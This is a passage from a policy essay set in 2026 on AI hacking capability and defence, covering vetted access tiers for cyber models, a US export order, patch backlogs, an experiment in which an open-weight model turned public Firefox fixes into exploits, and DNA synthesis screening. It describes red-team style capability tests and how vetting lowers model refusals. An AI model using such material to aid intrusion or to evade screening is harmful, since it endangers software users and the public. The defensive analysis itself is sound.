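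Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before anything goes wrong, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its second reason for running the model itself was that the logs contained stolen credentials it did not want to send to another company, a problem that a hosted model with no refusals would not have solved.

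### Vetting people as well as prompts

The case for vetting users can be put in terms of odds. When a request arrives, the odds that it comes from an attacker rather than a defender are

odds(attacker) × *P*(request | attacker) / *P*(request | defender).

The first term is the odds that the requester is malicious, before anyone reads the request. The fraction compares how likely malicious and legitimate users are to send that particular text, and it is the only part a classifier can estimate from the request. If criminals and penetration testers are equally likely to ask for the same exploit in the same words, the fraction equals one, and even a perfect classifier can't use the text to tell them apart.

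Vetting reduces the share of requests that come from criminals. Suppose that one in a hundred anonymous people who ask for a browser exploit is a criminal, but only one in ten thousand of those who ask from vetted security firms is. A developer that answers only the second group would help a hundredth as many criminals per request. The approach fails if a vetted employee turns criminal or someone steals a vetted account, and many of the conditions described below are about protecting accounts.

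Anthropic applied the idea in its strictest form in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, and the listed price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

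In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the main criterion as the damage that an attack on the organisation's code could do. For most members, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new members supply software that other organisations rely on. The criterion seems a sensible way to ration a scarce capability, because a fix in widely used software protects everyone who installs it, including people who could never have joined the programme.

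A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and reserved Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. This improves on the April arrangement because a developer no longer has to withhold a whole model because of one dangerous skill. Programmers and office workers can use Fable 5 for everything else.

That still left out many security professionals who were not important enough for Glasswing but whose work Fable 5 blocked. Anthropic and OpenAI now run graded programmes for them. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, and the terms OpenAI published for its Daybreak programme in November.

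| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Identity check, multi-factor login, short-lived access keys |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Proof of past work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
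| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems and the like | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work | Identity check; a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised hacking models and exploit development | Separate approval, and a further one for GPT-6 Cyber |

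Both companies keep some restrictions. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in all three tiers, and warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work. Its biology safeguards also stay in place.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how much difference the tiers make. OpenAI sent its models requests for advanced techniques, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model, it still completed only 2.0%, because the model's own refusal training remained. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has additional training and is reserved for Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The test measures how willing a model is to comply, which does not guarantee better work. On another OpenAI test, which scored models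 on finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did slightly worse than Sol, apparently because it wrote shorter reports.

Daybreak Blue is of limited use to anyone who wants the newest models. As of November, it reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but had no effect on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Red reduced refusals on those three. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions, so independent researchers generally have to choose between an older model that refuses less and the best model with its ordinary refusals. OpenAI was working on extending Blue to Astra.

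Vetted users also accept more surveillance. Anthropic normally requires them to let it keep their data so that its staff can review conversations its software has flagged. Organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this for internal work, and the company plans to let some customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI uses monitoring and signed legal statements, and approval for Daybreak does not include a promise to delete data. These rules help developers spot stolen accounts and dishonest employees, but they also make the programmes unattractive to a company that, like Hugging Face, has a log full of live credentials.

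Companies also need to apply for access before an attack. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. The attack on Hugging Face lasted four days, so a company that applies on the day it discovers a break-in may get access only after much of the damage is done.

### The June 2026 order

Vetted access can also end abruptly. On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

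Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from Anthropic, but the basic facts are undisputed. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a copy of the decision reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Only US organisations regained access at first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's foreign members when the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

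Security professionals objected in an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter, and SC Media counted 126 signatures within days. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without hindering attackers, since GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7 could also do what had alarmed the government. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real, but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack.

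It is hard to say how much the order harmed defenders. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos through Glasswing, and US members lost the newest version for two weeks or a little longer. But they had only had that version for three days, and the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so they should still have had the older Mythos Preview. Nobody seems to have documented an attack that succeeded because of the suspension, though such an attack would be hard to trace.

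The indirect harms may have been larger. After the episode ended, ordinary users of Fable 5 still faced extra false alarms from the new classifier. Wingrove and Metz also report that OpenAI, at the administration's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Any hospital or power company now has to consider that a model it builds its defences on could suddenly become unavailable.

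### Releasing weights in stages

A developer of open-weight models can also let defenders go first, but only for a while. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model, strengthened its safeguards and shared it with selected security partners. It also said it would restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters (Baptista and Chen) that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

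Z.ai had good reason to hesitate. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. It was well behind only at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5. A partner looking for bugs in its own code therefore had a tool about as good as the one Glasswing members were using.

For those two weeks, Z.ai's arrangement worked much like Anthropic's. The company ran the model, decided who could use it, and could watch what they did. None of this is true after the release, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

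A closed developer can keep its own model behind a vetting process permanently, but the defenders' head start ends when someone else releases an equally good model without one. Anthropic expected this from the beginning, and wrote in June that many other companies would probably have models of the Mythos class within six to twelve months. Z.ai differed in that it chose when its partners' advantage would end, and it chose a date very close. Glasswing members, by comparison, had been scanning their code with Mythos models since April.

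Even two weeks helps, because a partner can find serious flaws in that time and report them privately. But the people responsible for the code are much less likely to have written and tested all the fixes by then, and users are much less likely to have installed them.

### Small firms and volunteer maintainers

These programmes all favour large organisations. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, criticised the open letter against the June order partly for this reason. He pointed out to its signatories that most defenders could not use Mythos before the order and would not be able to afterwards, because Glasswing was closed to them.

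Volunteers who maintain open-source software are the most worrying case, because banks, hospitals and governments depend on their code. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, a Glasswing partner, writes in *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026) that advanced security tools have been a luxury for organisations with large budgets, while maintainers have had to manage on their own. He supports the programme because it offers maintainers the tools for free. But a free licence helps only the projects that someone has thought to include. Charities have a similar problem, and the International Civil Society Centre's *An Open Letter from Civil Society Leaders* appeals to funders, governments and technology companies for help.

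The application rules also limit which defenders get access. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, a small penetration-testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for a year and have two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work. A security company that wants to use Claude for its clients needs further approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts to the model. This last rule probably affects small organisations most, since they tend to buy security from other companies.

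Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a way to give open-source developers and small security teams advanced defensive tools, and argued that a few closed providers should not control such tools. It also offered to scan maintainers' public code for flaws. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this argument, but its complaint that these groups are excluded is fair. The scanning offer is separate from the argument for open access, because a company can scan other people's code without publishing its model's weights.

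Saxe wants closed models to be widely available with monitoring, and American companies to publish stronger open ones. He argues that defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers, besides having advantages in numbers and computing power. In his view, a skilled team of attackers can already get into almost any organisation with traditional methods, so AI helps them little, whereas defenders are losing and have strong reason to adopt new tools quickly. He points out that AI has been able to write convincing phishing messages for years without transforming crime.

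This is a reasonable argument about skilled attackers, but vetting is also meant to stop unskilled attackers from becoming skilled. Saxe was also writing on 1 July, before much of the year's evidence had come in. In August, researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That fits his view that attackers prefer open tools, but it makes his claim that "the sky is not falling" a little less reassuring.

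His list of what defenders should fix also weakens his case against restrictions. It includes administration pages that anyone on the internet can reach, missing multi-factor authentication, and old software with known flaws. A company can fix most of these with ordinary tools and a model that refuses to write exploits. Restrictions do the most harm to defenders who search for unknown flaws, test networks by attacking them, or respond to break-ins.

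Anthropic largely accepts the objection about numbers. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It did not provide them because, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model to everyone. Fable 5 followed a week later with safeguards that were strong but not very precise.

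In August, Anthropic tried a way around the problem. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that misuse is most likely when people can prompt a model directly. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security service can instead submit code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs from Mythos 5, but they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic is also building the model into other companies' security products on the same principle, and has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software.

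This looks like the best available compromise, but it has limits. At launch, only customers on Anthropic's enterprise plans could scan with Mythos 5. The service is also safe only if customers scan code that belongs to them, because a list of unrepaired flaws in a popular open-source library would be useful to criminals too. And it doesn't help anyone who needs to question the model about an attack in progress, as Hugging Face did.

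In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed a letter titled *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reports that the signatories asked AI laboratories to give their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure providers, and asked governments to help coordinate and pay for defence. The first request also applied to the AI developers who signed the letter, and they have since widened their own programmes to some extent.

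Wider access would not help everyone equally, because finding flaws is no longer the slowest part of the work. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved to checking reports, disclosing them and producing patches. Zemlin describes maintainers already struggling to keep up with bug reports, many written by AI. If every small security team could search open-source code with a Mythos-class model, the same volunteers would receive even more reports. They need access to models that can write patches, as well as the time and money to review those patches.

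## How fast software can be hardened

Someone has to find a flaw in a program, confirm that it is real, and report it to the maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and release a patch, and the flaw stays dangerous until users install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but the other steps still depend heavily on people, so they now largely determine *H*, the time that hardening takes.

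One of the flaws Claude Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic, the model built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge security certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers had fixed the flaw by late May 2026. But wolfSSL is built into other companies' products, so those companies then had to include the fix in their own updates, and device owners had to install them.

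### Finding a flaw and checking it

Language models found fewer than 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). This kind of search is easy to scale up because a company can run many copies of a model at once, and a crash is an immediate sign that the model may have found a flaw.

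A crash does not show whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in normal use, how much damage he could do, or whether someone has already fixed the problem. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to answer these questions. Their staff reproduce each flaw and reassess its severity. Someone then checks for existing fixes and writes a detailed report for the software's maintainers.

By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these serious candidates and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, though only 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had rated them. Most of the unreviewed serious candidates were therefore probably real too, and someone else with a similar model could find them.

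### From report to patch

By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days so that the maintainers can fix it. If the maintainers release a patch sooner, the finder usually waits about 45 more days before publishing details so that users can update.

Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

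Anthropic also wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched. If so, it leaves out the 455 still unpatched, and the average for all the flaws could be much longer.

The company gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an overloaded system. The first reason was much weaker by November. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the company's first public totals for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

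| | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | about 640 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | about 150 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | about 23 |

All 1,596 flaw reports filed by May were more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in those reports, maintainers would have fixed fewer than 40% of them. The true maximum is somewhat higher because some reports turned out to be duplicates and Anthropic may have missed some patches.

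At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 unpatched flaws that Anthropic had reported. This overestimates the time needed, since some of those reports are wrong or describe bugs that don't need fixing. Still, finding flaws faster would gain little. Reviewers had examined only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, so a better model would mostly have added to the unreviewed ones.

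### The dispute over the fixes

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks the results are much worse than Anthropic's dashboard suggests. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 37,966 findings. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but marked only 15 more as fixed. Garrity also found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. These made up about 0.5% of the year's entries, and he knew of attackers exploiting only two of them.

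KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German site for IT professionals, checked these numbers against Anthropic's own. The numbers were right, but the site disagreed with Garrity about what they meant. The 217 are only the flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, whereas Anthropic knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. The ledger also covers only flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects, so it leaves out those that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and repair in their own products. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and closes its post with an advertisement.

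Garrity's research suggests 217 is too low, since he found twice as many catalogued flaws as the ledger lists as fixed. He also notes that Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently and in batches, so the figure of 15 fixes in two months may partly reflect delays in recording fixes.

Garrity also seems to have misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of the company's own findings, but he took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. Anthropic withdraws an entry if someone else had already reported the flaw, and it had withdrawn only 419, for various reasons. Other people do sometimes find the flaws first. VulnCheck pointed out in June that the security company Aisle had found and fixed a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library well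 before Anthropic reported it.

The low number of exploited flaws could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that maintainers fixed them before criminals noticed. Real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws anyway, as *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found.

Garrity is right about the main problem, though. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. Partners may have repaired thousands more in their own software, but nobody outside those companies can check.

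### Firms that repair their own code

Hardening can go much faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code, as at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). With Mythos Preview, Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 alone.

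Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security service, with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the service's first three weeks. A person at the company must approve each suggested repair before it goes into the product, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*. Anthropic thinks these companies were faster than open-source projects mainly because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. It did not say how many flaws the service had found or how serious they were, so nobody can compare the 2,100 directly with the 75 patches for open-source projects. The explanation is still convincing, because an employee can ask the colleague who wrote the code, test the repair on the company's own systems and put it into the next release.

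Even Mozilla still had flaws to fix in November, when EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that another model had found 81 more and suggested fixes for them. Some may be in code that Mozilla wrote after the spring. If others were there all along, one thorough scan with the best model available at the time is not enough.

### Volunteers at the limit

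The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 and delayed their next release by two weeks. A flood of reports had put them under what lead developer Daniel Stenberg called huge pressure for about four months. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) described the break as a real vacation.

In May, the curl team expected to publish 55 CVEs by the end of the year. By mid-September it had published 45 and had another 20 waiting, according to Daniel Stenberg's weekly email, *Daniel's week* (18 September 2026). The team therefore shortened its usual eight-week release cycle to six weeks, and the October release fixed 24 flaws. By the following week, Stenberg was receiving about ten reports a day.

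A patch for the newest version of a program helps only people who use that version. Many companies stay on an older one because they have tested their products with it, so someone has to rework each patch to fit. Stenberg's team does this for three older versions of curl, and only paying customers get the reworked patches. In August, Stenberg spent a week on 93 of them, with a little help from a colleague, and the October release required another 55.

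The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, followed curl's example and paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October. Unpaid volunteers do most of this work (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). The foundation's security team had published 146 CVEs by late October, compared with three in all of 2025. No emergency occurred during the break, which suggests that projects can pause briefly without disaster, although three weeks is weak evidence. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, another encryption library, plan to stop altogether in April 2027.

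Anthropic's latest attempt to speed up the process shifts more of the checking to maintainers. Since October, projects have been able to join its OSS Scanner programme and receive the model's findings without waiting for human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and says the service is for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Stenberg joined and received 45 findings in one batch. About a week later, he considered five to be confirmed vulnerabilities and almost all the rest ordinary bugs. Another 25 arrived in early December, all of low severity, and he put them off until after the next release.

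Anthropic had also been sending unreviewed findings in bulk to maintainers who asked for them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the number at nearly 5,000 in early October. By November, Anthropic's count had dropped to 3,225, apparently mostly because the company found that many of the reports were duplicates. Maintainers may therefore have spent time reading duplicates.

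KIberblick also uses AI to search open-source code for flaws, on a much smaller scale than Anthropic. It checks each finding before reporting it and includes a proof. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported, compared with 12% for Anthropic. KIberblick has an interest in praising its own method, and its 15 projects each received only a few reports, which are easier to handle than a large number. Still, the difference is some evidence that careful checking gets more flaws fixed.

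AI can write patches too, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept them. Stenberg reported in December that curl had a record number of new contributors, many of them apparently using AI. He welcomed the help but now spends more time reviewing their changes. In October, he had limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, partly because some did not seem to understand the code their AI tools had written.

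Money could buy more of this attention. Through Glasswing, Anthropic gave $4 million directly to open-source security organisations, compared with the $100 million in usage credits it promised to the programme's participants. Credits pay for more computing, but the maintainers are short of people who know the code and have time to read a patch.

### The patch gap

Fixing a flaw in open-source software can make users less safe for a while. Anyone can read the fix as soon as a developer adds it to the public code, but users get it only with the next release. During this delay, called the patch gap, an attacker can use the fix to work out what is wrong with the version that everyone is still using. In the past, this took an expert considerable time.

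Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tested whether an open-weight model could now do it. It gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information public on the day of that version's release. Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to them, but the model identified them. The model then had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

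GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues put the cost at about $1,000 per version, but they spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. Someone starting from nothing would therefore pay well over $1,000 for the first attack and much less for each later one.

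The researchers spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome without success. They warn against concluding that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have worked. The result still suggests that a browser's other protections can make a public fix much less useful to an attacker.

This was partly true of Firefox too. To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed a flaw that nobody had reported, as well as the published fixes. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model found this flaw again in every attempt. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. Still, it is worrying that a model anyone can download found a serious flaw in a program whose developers had been using Mythos Preview since the spring.

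Suppose that attackers need *E* days to turn a published fix into an exploit, and that a user installs the update *D* days after the fix becomes public. The user is then exposed for

*D* − *E*

days. When *E* was several weeks, someone who updated promptly was hardly exposed at all. With *E* at two days or less, a user who gets the fix a week after it becomes public is exposed for at least five days. Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates, which is very fast by the industry's standards. Router makers and phone makers often take weeks or months.

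Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. The curl team, by contrast, has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public since 26 October, because managing them all in secret had become too much work. This is probably the right choice for a tired team, but it is risky because attackers can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Secrecy also protects less than it used to. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows update repairs even though Microsoft does not publish the code.

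### Installing the update

Browsers update themselves, but companies usually test a patch before they install it, in case it breaks something. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days after disclosure to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days for other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The difference is surprisingly small, since organisations ought to patch the flaws that criminals are already using first.

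The data are from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so they predate Glasswing. Organisations may have become faster at installing updates since then, but they also have more to install, because Microsoft broke its own record for security updates three months in a row.

Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, in which 86% to 97% of unrepaired serious flaws were more than 90 days old. The figures show that many firms have a backlog of serious flaws that they may never fix. They do not show that firms take more than 90 days to fix nine flaws in ten, because a flaw fixed within a week drops out of the count almost immediately, while an ignored one stays in it for years.

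Attackers are much quicker. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports the security company Rapid7's finding that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026. That average includes only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. Rapid7 saw AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked, though investigators cannot always tell whether an attacker used a model. Slow patching was evidently a serious weakness before criminals made much use of AI.

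From these figures, a rough estimate of *H* for a single open-source flaw is a little over four months: two weeks to write the patch, four weeks' wait for the next release on an eight-week cycle, and 87 days for a typical organisation to install it. This estimate mixes averages from different kinds of software and leaves out the time a report waits for a reviewer. Most of Anthropic's candidates have no foreseeable review date. A company that writes its own web service can skip most of these steps and finish in days. For a device whose maker no longer provides updates, *H* is effectively infinite.

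### Protection that does not wait for a patch

Some defences work even against flaws nobody has found yet. Anthropic's advice to network defenders in May included safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs. An organisation can start on all of these without waiting for a maintainer or a software company.

Default settings matter because most people never change them. If an administrator switches off an unused feature or closes a login page to the public internet, an attacker cannot exploit a flaw in it from outside. Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password much less useful. It would have helped less against Epoch's Firefox attack, which could also steal the cookies that keep a user logged in, because an attacker with those cookies does not need to log in.

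Segmentation and logs help once an intruder is inside. Hugging Face's staff, for example, relied on their logs to work out what happened in July.

These measures also give an organisation more time to patch, but it has to use that time on the right flaws. Tsarfaty and Begam recommend ranking flaws by how likely attackers are to exploit them, whether the affected system is exposed, and how much damage a break-in could do. For example, a hospital that cannot install every update this month can start with the internet-facing server that holds patient records.

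Anthropic said that none of its advice was new. Security agencies have recommended multi-factor authentication for years, yet in July 2026 Saxe still included it in his list of things defenders should fix. An organisation that has put off such basic precautions for years may not do much with a few extra months.

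## How fast biological defences can be built

A browser can download its own security updates, but biological defences have to reach people physically. Someone has to manufacture and distribute masks and vaccines, or get hundreds of companies in many countries to check what they sell and to whom. The owner of a hacked system can also usually rebuild it, whereas a contagious pathogen could spread around the world after a single release. So a defence that stops nine attackers in ten, which is good by the standards of computer security, may not be good enough against biological attacks.

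A biological attacker still has most of his work to do after an AI model answers his question, which helps defenders. He has to obtain materials and spend weeks or months in a laboratory, and each purchase gives someone a chance to notice him. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, notes that no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Every estimate of how well these defences work therefore comes from modelling and tests.

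### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order DNA online from companies that make it to a customer's specification. Companies that screen orders use software to compare each sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also check who the customer is, for example by looking up their publications and employer and checking sanctions lists. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or report the customer.

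Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared DNA synthesis with more than 200 other possible intervention points and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA. A supplier can also learn something about a buyer's purpose from a DNA order, but not from an order for pipettes. Only about 200 companies worldwide make DNA long enough to contain whole genes.

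Some of these companies have screened voluntarily for more than a decade, but many still don't, or do it badly. The guide gives a first-hand account of having a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome delivered to a shared office without anyone asking a question. Cost is now a weak reason not to screen. Free software can check the sequences, and one study found that AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, while a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. But a company that screens pays the full cost and may lose impatient customers, even though everyone benefits.

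IFP's guide therefore calls for laws, with a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening by 2030. It bases the target on a model of an attacker who tries one supplier after another. A simplified version shows why partial coverage achieves so little. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen and *e* the chance that screening catches a dangerous order. An attacker who picks a supplier at random gets his order with probability

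*p* = 1 − *ce*.

If a supplier blocks him, let *r* be the chance that the police stop him or he gives up. Otherwise he tries again. His overall chance of success is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*),

which is the formula for banned accounts in another setting. With *e* at 90% and an invented 50% for *r*, he succeeds 90% of the time when a fifth of suppliers screen, 71% when half do and 44% when four-fifths do. Each extra supplier helps more than the last, but 44% is still uncomfortably high. The full model gives screening more credit because it also counts attackers who never place an order for fear of being caught.

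The guide supports this point about deterrence with the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison seems to overstate how well screening deters, because a professional thief steals so many cars that even a small risk per theft eventually gets him caught, whereas a bioterrorist might need to succeed only once. The deterrent also disappears if the bioterrorist can find out which suppliers do not screen.

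### The rules in late 2026

The US government first issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), it revised the guidance in 2023 and then made screening a condition of research funding, but a 2025 executive order overrode that condition and left the future of the rules uncertain. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

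The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarizes the policy's main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, using a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 rules let suppliers vouch for their own compliance, but NIST will now test suppliers with simulated attacks. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

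The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but will not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to all US suppliers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter calling for such a law, as did leaders of American DNA companies. NTI wants Congress to pass a screening law early in 2027 and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules, so universal coverage in the United States is unlikely before 2028.

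*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, says that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers. Buyers need this list, but Sentinel Bio's staff had warned in June that such lists help attackers work out which companies to avoid. The harm is limited because a company missing from the list may still screen orders, but the list does make it easier for an attacker to guess which companies don't.

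Other governments are further behind. As of June, the British government had named mandatory screening as a priority, the EU had included it in its planned Biotech Act, and New Zealand had introduced a bill, but none had a working mandate. A cost-benefit analysis for Britain estimated that each £1 spent on mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits from preventing pandemics.

Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. In at least one case, a German supplier adopted a better screening tool so that its customers could qualify for US research grants.

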